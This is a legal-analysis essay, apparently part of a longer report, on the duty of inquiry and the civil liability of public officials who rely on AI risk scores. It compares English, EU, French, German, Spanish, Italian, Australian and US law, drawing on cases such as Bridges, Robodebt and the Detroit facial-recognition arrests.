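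*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) collects cases that claimants won in areas including planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax. In one, Birmingham City Council took steps to acquire a woman's property compulsorily without inspecting the inside or requiring documents about whether anybody lived there. The judge held that no rational authority could have thought these inquiries sufficient. In another, the Home Office rejected a man's claim to be a trafficking victim even though an arresting officer had noted signs of trafficking and a later police email was inconsistent with the officer's account. The Home Office should have dealt with the conflict or suspended the investigation.

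These officials did not need unusual expertise to see what was missing. The second case is the closer comparison for a caseworker with a risk score, because the score may conflict with the file. The caseworker would still need to investigate that conflict.

Tomlinson and colleagues add that the duty does not cover information that emerges after the decision, unless the decision-maker should have had it at the time. A flaw in a tool that is discovered after a decision therefore does not automatically make that decision unlawful. But once a public body has measured the flaw, it can hardly argue that the information was unavailable for later decisions. DWP, for example, measured such a flaw when it found that flags on older claimants were less often correct.

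### Inquiring into the tool

These cases all concern facts about a person, a building or a plan. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should also cover whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is required depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. A tool used only to choose which file an official opens first would therefore need less investigation than one whose score usually determines the result.

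Suitability is whether the tool predicts what the official has to decide. Huq's example comes from homelessness law. Councils in England owe more help to a homeless person in "priority need", and one way to qualify is to be vulnerable for a reason such as old age, mental illness or disability. A council might have a tool that learned from its officers' past findings and forecasts whether an officer would find a new applicant vulnerable. But the statute requires the council to decide whether the applicant is actually vulnerable, which the tool doesn't predict.

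The difference can be large even if the tool looks excellent in testing. Suppose 40 of 100 past applicants were vulnerable in law, and officers recognised 30 of them but wrongly rejected the other ten. A tool that reproduced every past finding would be 100% accurate against the council's records but would miss a quarter of the vulnerable applicants.

The legal test may also have changed since the officers made those findings. Loveland (2017), in *Changing the meaning of 'vulnerable' under the homelessness legislation*, writes that the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Hotak v Southwark* appears to have significantly changed how people understood vulnerability. Councils had been comparing applicants with ordinary homeless people, who are often in poor health. The court told them to compare the applicant with an ordinary person who becomes homeless. This test is easier to pass, and a tool trained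 mostly on findings from before 2015 would apply the older, harder test.

A housing officer could spot this problem without technical expertise. They would need to know that the tool forecasts findings, roughly which years its data cover, and what happened in *Hotak*. A data scientist who did not know housing law might well miss it, because the test results would look normal.

The problem is worse when an applicant asks the council to review its decision. Local Government Lawyer notes that the reviewing officer must actively and independently reconsider the case. A prediction of what officers usually decide does little to show whether the original officer made a mistake.

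Reliability is how often the tool is right, and for whom. Sales suggests, drawing on work by the legal scholar Marion Oswald, that courts should examine whether the human decision-maker considered:

- whether the tool's inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the tool performs in live use
- how important the matters outside its calculation are
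- how uncertain the causal relationship is between the inputs and the predicted outcome

An experienced caseworker with a one-page description of the tool could deal with the first and third of these. The fourth takes some AI competence. For example, a recent change of address may be common among fraudulent claims without causing fraud or showing that this claimant is dishonest. No caseworker working alone can measure how accurate the tool is in live use, so someone else has to measure it and pass on the result.

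It is less clear how much of that result the deciding official must personally know. English law usually treats a civil servant's decision as the minister's, but it does not treat everyone in a department as knowing what their colleagues know. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to assume that a minister knew everything his officials knew. He could rely on a summary if it contained everything essential to the decision. If the same approach applies further down the hierarchy, an evaluation that stays with the data team would do little to support a caseworker's decision, but giving the caseworker a short, accurate summary might be enough.

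Officials still need to make these inquiries when a tool is called "advisory". *AI in local decision-making* (Cordingley, 2026) advises councils that what matters is how their officers make decisions in practice. A council that cannot explain where the key inputs came from, or how good they are, may struggle to show that it was properly informed.

### Craig's stricter test

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough for this. Huq reports that Craig would make the duty of inquiry more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, or have courts review the decision more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

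Huq replies that the ordinary standard can already do this. The information that a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies heavily on a prediction, facts about the tool's reliability may become so central that deciding without them is irrational. The authority would then have to inquire further, even though the court's threshold for intervening had not changed.

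The two approaches would probably lead to the same result if an authority made no inquiries at all, but they can differ if it made limited ones. Suppose a council adopts a tool because the supplier reports 90% accuracy in another city, and never tests it on its own residents. Under Huq's approach, the claimant must show that no reasonable council could have been satisfied with the report. Some judges would say that a busy council could. Under a stricter test, the judge would have more freedom to decide whether relying on the report was good enough.

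Both Huq's and Craig's positions have some support in case law. Tomlinson and colleagues note that, as the Supreme Court has recognised, the intensity of *Wednesbury* review varies with the context, which helps Huq. But they also describe a 2021 claim that the Home Office had collected too little data before setting a cut-off date for certain immigration applications. The judge accepted that a duty of inquiry applied to a decision about a whole system, but called *Wednesbury* "a necessarily high test for a claimant" and refused permission for the case to proceed. A court is more likely to accept Huq's argument, since it needs no change in the law. Craig's concern is still fair, because most claimants know far less about the tool than the authority does.

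Sales proposes procedural changes that would address part of this imbalance. If there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the authority to explain how its tool works and what results it produces. Authorities could also be required to disclose relevant facts before a claim begins, and courts could be more willing to extend the three-month limit for bringing one.

If a claimant proved that an authority knew too little about its tool, thousands of other decisions might have the same flaw. Sales expects that courts may need to devise orders that do justice to the claimant but give the authority time to fix a system that generally works. So a ruling against the tool might not annul every decision that relied on it.

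Judges have had few chances to settle these questions. Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* counted 55 algorithmic tools on the charity's register of government automation in 2025 and warned of a lack of judicial scrutiny. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, included a project on automated decisions in the public sector in England and Wales in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025). The project's definition is wide enough to cover tools that leave some of the decision to a human. The Commission describes building a coherent legal framework as arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". The project could lead to general legislation, reforms for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice.

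New Zealand has begun similar work. According to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the justice minister asked for a review that includes technology used to assist human decision-makers. The commission's president worries about poor practice and government liability, but also about "unnecessary risk aversion" among agencies that do not know what the law requires.

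### Why a human check was not enough in *Bridges*

The English appeal decision that comes closest to these questions is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police used live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, whom the cameras had probably scanned twice, challenged its use on several grounds, including the public sector equality duty. This duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that such software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often, and that the police had not properly investigated this.

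The lower court rejected the argument, partly because of what it called a failsafe. The police took no action against anyone unless an officer had reviewed the possible match and personally concluded that the faces were the same. In principle, this is a good human check, since the officer sees both images and can disagree with the software before anything happens to the person.

The Court of Appeal held that an officer's later check of individual matches did not satisfy the equality duty. The duty concerns how a public body decides to adopt and keep using a technology, so the check could not replace an inquiry into the software. People also make mistakes when they identify faces. Goudie (2020) notes in *PSED* that the court valued process because it tends to produce better-informed decisions and makes public bodies accountable whatever the outcome.

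An officer who checks matches one by one also cannot see how error rates differ between groups. If the cameras scanned 1,000 black women and 10,000 white men, and the software produced ten false matches in each group, the error rate for the women would be ten times as high. A police witness had reviewed the matches for signs of bias, but the police did not know the race and sex of everybody scanned, because the system deleted the data of unmatched people almost immediately.

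Under this duty, the government has to test an algorithm for discrimination, so Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The lower court had relied on the lack of evidence of bias, but the Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking such information. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a ruling on whether the government or the affected person has to do the testing.

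The police could not blame the supplier, either. Goulding, a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, notes in *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections* (2021) that they had no access to the manufacturer's information and had not tested the software properly. The court understood why a company might keep its training data confidential, but the duty still belonged to the police. They could have met it by testing the software themselves or having it independently verified. The judgment therefore requires a police force to obtain technical expertise, without requiring the officer who uses the software to have any.

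Bridges won declarations from the Court of Appeal that the police had acted unlawfully, including by breaching the equality duty. The declarations did not award him money, and the court made no order on costs.

*Bridges* concerned a statutory duty about discrimination, so it does not settle Huq's argument. An official who used a tool that was equally unreliable for everyone might comply with the equality duty but still act irrationally. But the two duties overlap, and Tomlinson and colleagues cite judges who read a *Tameside*-style duty of inquiry into the equality duty.

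Parliament's human rights committee drew a similar conclusion about people who review automated decisions. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's September report as saying that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. The committee and Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, set conditions for a real review that are much like the ICO's. The officers in *Bridges* may have met those conditions for individual matches, but they still could not have measured the software's bias.

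### Relying on a specialist without being one

Officials relied on doctors and engineers long before they had risk scores, and European courts and legislatures have developed rules about how much a layperson must check. Under Article 3:9 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, a public body that bases a decision on an adviser's investigation of facts or conduct must satisfy itself that the adviser investigated carefully. An official with a medical report should check, for example, that the doctor saw the patient and had the relevant records, and that the conclusions follow from the findings, but does not have to repeat the examination.

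The article does not literally cover software, because the Act defines an adviser as a person or body with a legal task of giving advice. An official could still take the same approach to a prediction, by checking that the tool had the correct data about the claimant and that somebody competent had tested it on similar cases. The last part of the medical check is harder to apply, because a careful layperson can follow the reasoning in a doctor's report, but a black-box score may come with none. In that case, the official has to rely more on the test results than they would with a human expert.

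In France, a public body that makes a decision about someone using only an algorithm must master the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to that person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether legislation is constitutional, set this requirement in decision 2018-765 DC, when it upheld the part of a law that let public bodies make more individual decisions this way. An algorithm that revises its own rules cannot be the sole basis of a decision unless the public body controls and validates the changes.

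This standard is stricter than *Tameside*, because a public body could make reasonable inquiries and still be unable to give such an explanation. It applies only to decisions that an algorithm takes alone, so it doesn't cover an official who just consults a score. An institution can master an algorithm through its technical staff, so a caseworker would need those staff to explain it but wouldn't need their skills.

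### Does overriding take more knowledge than following?

In *Pfizer* (T-13/99), decided in 2002, the EU's General Court (then the Court of First Instance) suggested that it does. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because it feared antibiotic resistance. Its own scientific committee had not found the evidence strong enough to justify a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban and lost.

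The court held that an institution following an expert committee's opinion must check that the opinion's reasoning is full, consistent and relevant. An intelligent layperson can often do this. An institution that departs from the opinion must give specific reasons at a scientific level at least commensurate with the opinion's. It does not need to produce the science itself, and can go back to the same committee or use other evidence of comparable value, as the EU institutions did.

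If a benefits office applied this rule to its fraud tool, officials would need a data scientist's help to override a score but almost no help to follow one, so they would have a strong legal reason to follow it. But the comparison with *Pfizer* is weak in most individual cases. The scientific committee had studied the question that the institutions had to decide, while a score reflects what happened in broadly similar cases. The official may also have a document that the tool never used.

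Such a document can change the decision, as the worked example shows. The odds that a flagged claim was fraudulent were 16 to 49, or about 25%. Suppose the official confirms the tenancy with the landlord. If that confirmation is ten times as likely for an honest claim as for a fraudulent one, and the score did not already reflect it, the odds fall to 16 to 490, or about 3%. The official can then approve the claim with good reason, without knowing how the model works. But if 95% of the tool's flags had been right, the same confirmation would leave about a 66% chance of fraud. The official would need to know that the tool was that reliable, and would need stronger evidence to override it.

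An official who rejects the tool in general, however, needs evidence of the kind that *Pfizer* required, because a claim such as "this model is wrong about people over 55" covers thousands of cases. A caseworker who suspects such an error should report it to someone who can test for it. In the meantime, they can investigate each older claimant's file with particular care.

English law has no general rule that an official's reasons for overriding a prediction must be as technical as the prediction. A court would review the decision for rationality whether the official followed the prediction or overrode it, and following a prediction without thinking can be unlawful in its own right. Sales writes that using an automated system could be lawful where the official shows real oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. Officials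 need that competence whether they follow the prediction or override it.

Whether an official can show any of this may depend on what they wrote down at the time. Courts are reluctant to accept new reasons that a public body gives only after its decision is challenged, although Sales thinks they may have to be somewhat more flexible with automated systems. In the example above, a note that the landlord confirmed the tenancy would probably be enough to support an override, but "flagged as high risk" would not be enough to support a refusal, because it records no inquiry into the claimant's circumstances.

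## Who pays when an official relies on a wrong prediction?

Someone seeking compensation for a wrong decision has to bring a claim separate from judicial review, and has to prove more. In EU countries, claimants must typically show that they suffered harm, that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, as Botero Arcila explains in *AI Liability in Europe* (2023). In English negligence law, they must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care.

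When a claim succeeds, the public body nearly always pays, rather than the official. An official's ignorance of the tool is no excuse where the legal test is what a competent official would have done, but it can defeat a claim that depends on what that particular official knew.

### Negligence in English law

The official in the earlier example refused an honest claimant without opening the file, believing that a flag meant an 80% chance of fraud. If the claimant then fell behind with the rent, a negligence claim in England would probably fail, even though the official was plainly careless. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, a case from the 1980s, the Court of Appeal held that an officer who wrongly refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, largely because Parliament had provided a right of appeal. English courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial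 losses. If the court finds no duty of care, it does not go on to consider what the official knew about the tool.

*Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2026) argues that courts should recognise a duty when public bodies use algorithms to look for welfare fraud. It starts from *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which boys from a borstal, a detention centre for young offenders, got out at night and damaged a yacht while the three officers in charge of them were in bed. The Home Office argued that light supervision was a deliberate policy to teach the boys responsibility. The House of Lords accepted that an open regime was a matter of policy, but held that supervising the boys was an operational task and that the Home Office could be liable for doing it carelessly.

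On this approach, the decision to use an algorithm against fraud is policy, while processing claimants' information and deciding their claims are operational. Refusing a flagged claim without reading it is clearly operational. The threshold for flagging is harder to classify. Lowering it catches more fraud but also flags more honest people and takes more staff, so choosing where to set it looks like a policy decision. But setting it without measuring the error rates looks more like operational carelessness.

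Qian would extend the duty to the design of the system, relying on *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972). A council inspector had carelessly approved a building, and the Court of Appeal held the council liable because its extensive control over construction gave it a duty to exercise that control with care. A welfare department has at least as much control over its scoring system.

These cases are weak authority today. In 1990 the House of Lords overruled *Dutton* on financial loss, the kind of loss a wrongly refused benefit causes. As Qian acknowledges, English courts have relied less on the distinction between policy and operation since the late 1980s, partly because they feared a flood of claims. That fear has some basis here, since the campaign group Big Brother Watch found that the DWP had wrongly flagged over 200,000 people for possible fraud or error. Qian thinks claimants' vulnerability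 should outweigh that fear, which is an argument for changing the law.

A duty of care is easier to establish for physical injury than for financial loss. But if a wrong low score leads a probation officer to underestimate the danger and the offender attacks someone, the officer has failed to prevent harm that another person caused. English courts generally impose a duty in that situation only in exceptional cases, such as where the public body controlled the offender or had taken responsibility for the victim's safety. The Home Office controlled the boys in *Dorset Yacht*, but it would be harder to show the same control over someone on probation in the community.

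If there is a duty, the court compares the official with a competent person doing the same job, so the official's ignorance of what the score means is not a defence, even if nobody explained it. The lack of training may show that the employer was careless too.

The claimant must then prove causation, normally by showing that they would probably have avoided the harm if the official had taken proper care. Suppose a competent official would have cleared 400 of the 490 honest people flagged in the worked example after reading their files. An honest claimant about whom nothing else was known would have had an 82% chance of being paid, enough to make causation likely. If the files contained so little information that a competent official would have cleared only 200, the chance would be 41% and the claim would normally fail, although the official was just as careless. In practice, the claimant's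 own file would usually matter more than these averages.

The public body is vicariously liable for its employee's negligence. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises a July 2026 statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. According to the statement, an employer can be vicariously liable if an employee acts wrongfully while using AI, but nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because it is not a legal person. The statement does not cover issues specific to public authorities' use of AI, though nothing suggests that these authorities are exempt from the ordinary rule about employees.

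A wrong prediction is therefore not enough to make the public body liable. If the official used the tool carefully and still relied on a wrong prediction, the official has done no wrong for which the body could be vicariously liable. The claimant would have to show that the body itself had been careless, perhaps by buying the tool without testing it. An incompetent official can therefore make the claimant's case easier. The claimant may also sue the official, who remains liable even when the employer is vicariously liable, but the employer is the one with money. English employers can in principle recover what they pay from a negligent employee, but they seldom try.

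### Misfeasance and Robodebt

An official's ignorance counts for much more in misfeasance in public office, the common-law claim for abuse of power. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out what a claimant has to prove:

- a public officer did something beyond their powers while purporting to carry out their duties
- the officer knew that it was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was
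- the officer intended harm, knew it was likely or was recklessly indifferent to the risk
- the act caused damage

An official who honestly misunderstands a risk score does not commit misfeasance, however incompetent they are. An official might commit it if they know that most flags on older claimants are false and that the law requires an individual decision, but still refuse all the flagged claimants to meet a savings target.

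That judgment concerned liability for a faulty calculation by Robodebt, an Australian scheme that made no predictions and did not learn from past cases. Robodebt was therefore not AI in the sense used here. *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector* (Bateman and Powles, 2021) defines AI broadly enough to include it, but classes it as automation that follows fixed rules and treats machine learning separately.

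From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, their A$26,000 income would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The calculation would show A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight for which they had truthfully reported none. When people could not explain the difference, the department demanded money from them.

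Nobody needed technical expertise to see the mistake. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021), Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, said it should have been "obvious" that many welfare recipients do not have steady earnings. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it.

The claimants first sued for the return of the money and for negligence. Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021. Qian notes that Murphy doubted the claimants could establish a duty of care. Murphy was also not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, since a "stuff-up" seemed a better explanation than a conspiracy.

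A Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had not seen. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. Tribunals had later repeatedly rejected averaging. The claimants used this evidence to accuse five senior public servants, including the head of the Department of Human Services and its chief counsel, of misfeasance. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Justice Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026.

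The case settled, so no court decided whether any of the five had committed misfeasance, and the Commonwealth pays the whole sum. The judge thought the Commonwealth's vicarious liability would not have been difficult to establish. But the claim became much stronger once there was evidence of what officials knew. If officials already suspect a problem, choosing not to ask the department's lawyers or data scientists about it can increase the legal risk, because deliberately not finding out can be evidence of reckless indifference.

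### Germany's objective standard

The standard in German law is what the office requires. Under section 839 of the Civil Code, an official who intentionally or negligently breaches a duty owed to a member of the public must compensate that person. Article 34 of the constitution normally transfers this liability to the state or other public body, which can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

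Courts judge negligence by what a conscientious average official in the same post would know and do. Officials are expected to acquire the legal and administrative knowledge their work needs, so a caseworker who never learned to read a risk score can't use that as an excuse. The claimant does not have to prove what the caseworker understood. If the authority assigned untrained staff to the tool, a court may also find fault in how it organised the work, without blaming a particular person.

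An official's lack of expertise is therefore a financial risk mainly for the public body. Misunderstanding a base rate would probably be ordinary negligence, for which the state pays. Ignoring an on-screen warning that the tool does not work for a certain kind of case might be gross negligence, and the state could then ask the official to repay what it paid.

The law is less settled on how much knowledge of AI an office requires. Reading a score is plausibly part of the job if the authority expects officials to use one every day. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, claimants can argue that its requirement of competent, trained overseers shows what officials need to know to use a high-risk tool. Section 839 also limits what claimants can recover. If the official was merely negligent, they may have to seek compensation first from anyone else who can provide it. Claimants get nothing if they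 carelessly failed to use an available legal remedy that would have prevented the loss, such as a timely objection to the refusal.

### When a public body can recover from the official

French law distinguishes service faults from personal faults. A service fault is a mistake in doing the job, and the public body is liable for it in the administrative courts. A personal fault is separable from the job because it was private, malicious or exceptionally serious. Since the *Laruelle* decision of 1951, a public body that has compensated the victim of an official's personal fault has been able to recover the money from the official.

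An inexperienced French official who misreads a risk score is unlikely to be personally liable, because the mistake would almost always be a service fault. Inventing a high score to punish a claimant would be a personal fault. Between these extremes, an official who repeatedly ignored clear instructions could be personally liable, but merely lacking AI competence would hardly be serious enough.

Spanish law makes it easier to claim from the public body and, at least on paper, harder for the official to avoid repayment. Article 32 of Law 40/2015 covers harm from the "normal or abnormal" working of public services, so a claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must show a real loss that they had no legal duty to bear. The annulment of a decision does not by itself prove such a loss. Under Article 36, after paying the claimant, the public body must seek repayment from an official who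 acted intentionally or with serious fault or negligence.

The body must consider, among other things, the degree of fault and the staff's professional responsibility. Expertise could count against an official, because an analyst who knew that a model was failing and said nothing has a weaker excuse than an untrained clerk. But Spanish authorities have a reputation for rarely pursuing their staff for compensation, so the duty to recover it is probably less threatening than it sounds.

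Italy's national AI law, Law 132/2025, has the most alarming wording for officials. Article 14 allows public administrations to use AI only to support decisions, and leaves the person who decides solely responsible for the measures and procedures in which they used it. Read literally, the article might seem to place the whole cost of a wrong prediction on one caseworker.

Article 14 more likely has a narrower meaning, that the official may not shift responsibility for a decision to the software. Article 28 of the Italian constitution extends officials' civil liability to the state and public bodies, and an ordinary statute cannot remove that. Article 14 also requires administrations to adopt technical, organisational and training measures, so an authority that trained nobody would have a weak case for blaming its staff.

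Officials risk having to pay personally mainly in the Court of Auditors, which decides whether they must repay losses they caused to public funds. These losses can include compensation that the authority paid to a claimant. The court can hold officials liable only for intent or gross negligence. Under a temporary rule introduced in 2020, which expired at the end of 2025, they were liable for positive acts only if they acted with intent.

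Law 1/2026 then defined gross negligence to cover manifest breaches of the law, distortion of the facts, and findings that the file indisputably contradicts. Where there was no intent or unlawful enrichment, the official must repay at most 30% of the loss or twice their gross annual salary, whichever is lower. If an authority lost €50,000 through the gross negligence of an official earning €30,000, the official would owe at most €15,000.

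Under this definition, an official is more likely to be liable for ignoring the file than for misunderstanding the statistics. Suppose a tool flags a claimant for undeclared work, but the file contains indisputable proof that the job had ended. An official who finds that the claimant is still working has contradicted the file, which is one of the statutory forms of gross negligence. An official who read everything but gave the flag too much weight in a doubtful case would be harder to hold liable.

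### Immunity and training in the United States

American claimants often sue under a federal statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1983, which lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Officials can raise the defence of qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right so clearly established that a reasonable official would have known of it. Courts say it covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law".

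*Cahoo v. SAS* tested this defence after an automated system accused thousands of people in Michigan of fraud. The state's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it used fixed rules. Its logic trees could produce a fraud finding because a claimant had not returned a questionnaire or had chosen certain multiple-choice answers. When the state auditor reviewed 22,000 of these findings, 93% involved no fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

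In that first appeal, the court refused the officials immunity. The claimants alleged that the agency had ended their benefits without proper notice or a hearing, and earlier cases clearly forbade this. It made no difference that a computer had triggered the decision. But the court was only assuming the allegations were true, and it warned the claimants that they would later need evidence.

By 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had dismissed most of the officials from the case but refused immunity to two supervisors, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, over the questionnaires and notices that MiDAS sent out. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit reversed the refusal by two votes to one in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

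The evidence now concerned only four people, who had lost money months or years after the fraud findings. Before they lost it, the agency had sent them notices and given them a chance to appeal. The majority found no earlier case clearly establishing that such notices were inadequate. It added that it would have reached the same result if staff had done everything by hand.

Judge Batchelder dissented on the supervisors' immunity, writing that they appeared to be using their own incompetence as an excuse and that a jury could instead find they had knowingly broken the law. That criticism has force, but the supervisors won because the law on the notices was unclear, not because the majority accepted ignorance of the software as a defence. An expert in MiDAS would have had the same immunity. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending. In a separate class action, *Bauserman*, Michigan's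 Supreme Court allowed claims for money against the agency itself in 2022, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

Detroit's facial-recognition cases came closer to testing what an individual official should have understood. Facial recognition identifies people rather than predicting what they will do, but it also gives officials an uncertain lead that they have to check. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (US District Court, Eastern District of Michigan, 2025), police had a carjacking victim's description of a female suspect and images of her from a petrol station's cameras. A facial-recognition search with one of the images produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice. The victim then picked an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff from a line-up.

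Police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. The detective realised immediately that they had the wrong person, because the suspect on the video did not look pregnant. By then there was a valid warrant, and a superior told the detective to question Woodruff about her whereabouts. Woodruff was released that evening, and the charges were dropped in March.

The detective had missed an earlier warning. Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo on the upper right arm, but the detective had seen none on the woman in the video and left this out of the warrant request. The judge accepted that the omission "may have been negligent". But to overcome the warrant, Woodruff had to show that the detective made a materially false statement or omission deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, not just negligently. The judge found that Woodruff had not shown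 this.

The judge did not decide how unreliable facial recognition affects the grounds for an arrest, because the American Civil Liberties Union raised this point as an outside party and Woodruff's lawyers did not adopt it. A facial recognition search picks out people who look like the suspect, which makes it likely that a witness will choose the wrong person from the line-up that follows. A detective who understood this would give the witness's choice less weight. It is uncertain whether a court would hold an officer personally liable for not understanding it.

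Poor training matters more in a claim against the city. Under § 1983, a city is liable for an employee's violation of someone's rights only if the city's own policy or custom caused it. A failure to train staff can count as such a policy if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights. The officer's lack of expertise can then be evidence for the claimant, although one badly trained officer is rarely enough.

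Robert Williams made such a claim after police wrongly accused him of shoplifting. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes his allegations, including that the city had no policy on facial recognition when it used the technology in his case and had failed to train officers on its dangers. He also alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by omitting information from the warrant application. The city settled for $300,000 in June 2024, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

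The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the other terms. Detroit must train officers on the risks of facial recognition, and officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition search or a line-up that directly follows one. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The rule on line-ups would have helped Woodruff, who was arrested 16 months before the agreement. It also protects suspects when an officer has forgotten the training.

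The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes another Detroit case, in which a detective searched for a match using a distorted still that did not clearly show the thief's face. Police arrested the wrong man in 2019 and jailed him for over two days. He sued the detective and the city. An officer would not need to know much about AI to doubt a match based on such a picture.

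### What the EU directives leave to national law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in certain cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) finds that no successor has been proposed. Fault-based claims against officials and public bodies therefore still depend on national rules.

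For decision support, the loss of the directive matters less than it seems to. A recital to the proposal excluded harm that followed from a human assessment where the AI had only provided information or advice, on the reasoning that people can trace such harm to the human's decision in the ordinary way. If an official refused a claim after seeing a fraud score, the claimant would therefore probably have gained little from the directive. This reasoning seems to assume that causation is simple to establish when a human makes the decision, which is doubtful if the human nearly always follows the score.

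The new Product Liability Directive brings software and AI within the EU's no-fault liability regime, as the risk managers' body ISRM notes in *Oversight is the job judgement is what makes it real*. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but Bauer points out that courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or causation, for example where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

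The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. A family failed by a child-protection tool might be able to use it if a defect in the tool contributed to an injury. The directive does not cover discrimination on its own or purely financial loss, so the honest claimant who missed a rent payment could not use it. It may also be of little use where an authority built its own tool, because the rules are aimed at products supplied or used commercially.

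If a defect and a third party's conduct, such as an official's incompetent use of the tool, both caused the injury, the supplier remains fully liable to the injured person, although it may be able to seek a contribution from the public body under national law. But the supplier can argue that the tool was not defective and that the official ignored clear instructions. The dispute about the product would then include what the official understood.

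Britain has no equivalent reform yet. Whittaker writes that Britain's existing product liability law is unlikely to cover pure software. Public bodies and suppliers can agree by contract how to divide the cost, but the contract alone does not give an injured member of the public a claim.

In the EU, people can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for harm caused by a breach of the regulation, including distress. An organisation that was involved escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. An incompetent reviewer can expose the public body to such a claim, because a decision made without meaningful human involvement may be unlawful. The claimant would still have to prove that the breach caused the harm.

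### Does fault follow control?

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar at the Universidad Central del Este, proposes as a general principle that human fault should depend on who could really control the decision and whether they used that control, neither of which a signature alone proves. The paper develops this idea through Spanish and French law. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum recommended it in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026).

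The paper sets four conditions for effective control. In the benefits office, they might mean the following:

- **Access to relevant information.** The official can see the claimant's documents and what the authority knows about the tool's errors.
- **Functional understanding.** The official knows what the score measures and how often a flag is right.
- **A real possibility of contradiction.** The official has the time and evidence to disagree, and does not get into trouble for doing so.
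- **Effective power to intervene.** The official can change the result before it affects the claimant.

Functional understanding is the only condition that concerns AI competence. The others depend mostly on how the public body organises the work. An official who has to approve 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. Even a professor of statistics could not contradict many wrong flags at that speed. Silva Urdaneta treats records of what happened as evidence of control, not as a fifth condition. That seems right, because a detailed log does not give the official more time.

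*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports the emphasis on organisation and design. It finds that human oversight arrangements can fail in ways that are often outside the overseer's control, and warns against scapegoating them.

The conditions fit Robodebt well. An ordinary employee might have recognised that averaging was wrong but could not have rewritten the scheme. Senior officials had much more access to legal advice and more power to stop it. In *Woodruff*, the detective had the criminal record and could have investigated further before requesting the warrant. On the day of the arrest, she understood the mistake but could no longer correct it herself. A court using these conditions would therefore look for fault mainly before she requested the warrant. The actual claim failed because American law required more than negligence.

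DWP's fraud check is a harder case because the employee never sees the score, and so seems to lack both information and functional understanding. But they can still read the claimant's documents and decide independently. If they refuse an honest claimant without reading anything, not understanding the model is no excuse. The conditions work better if they are based on whether the official could control the decision, and require an understanding of the tool only where the official relies on it.

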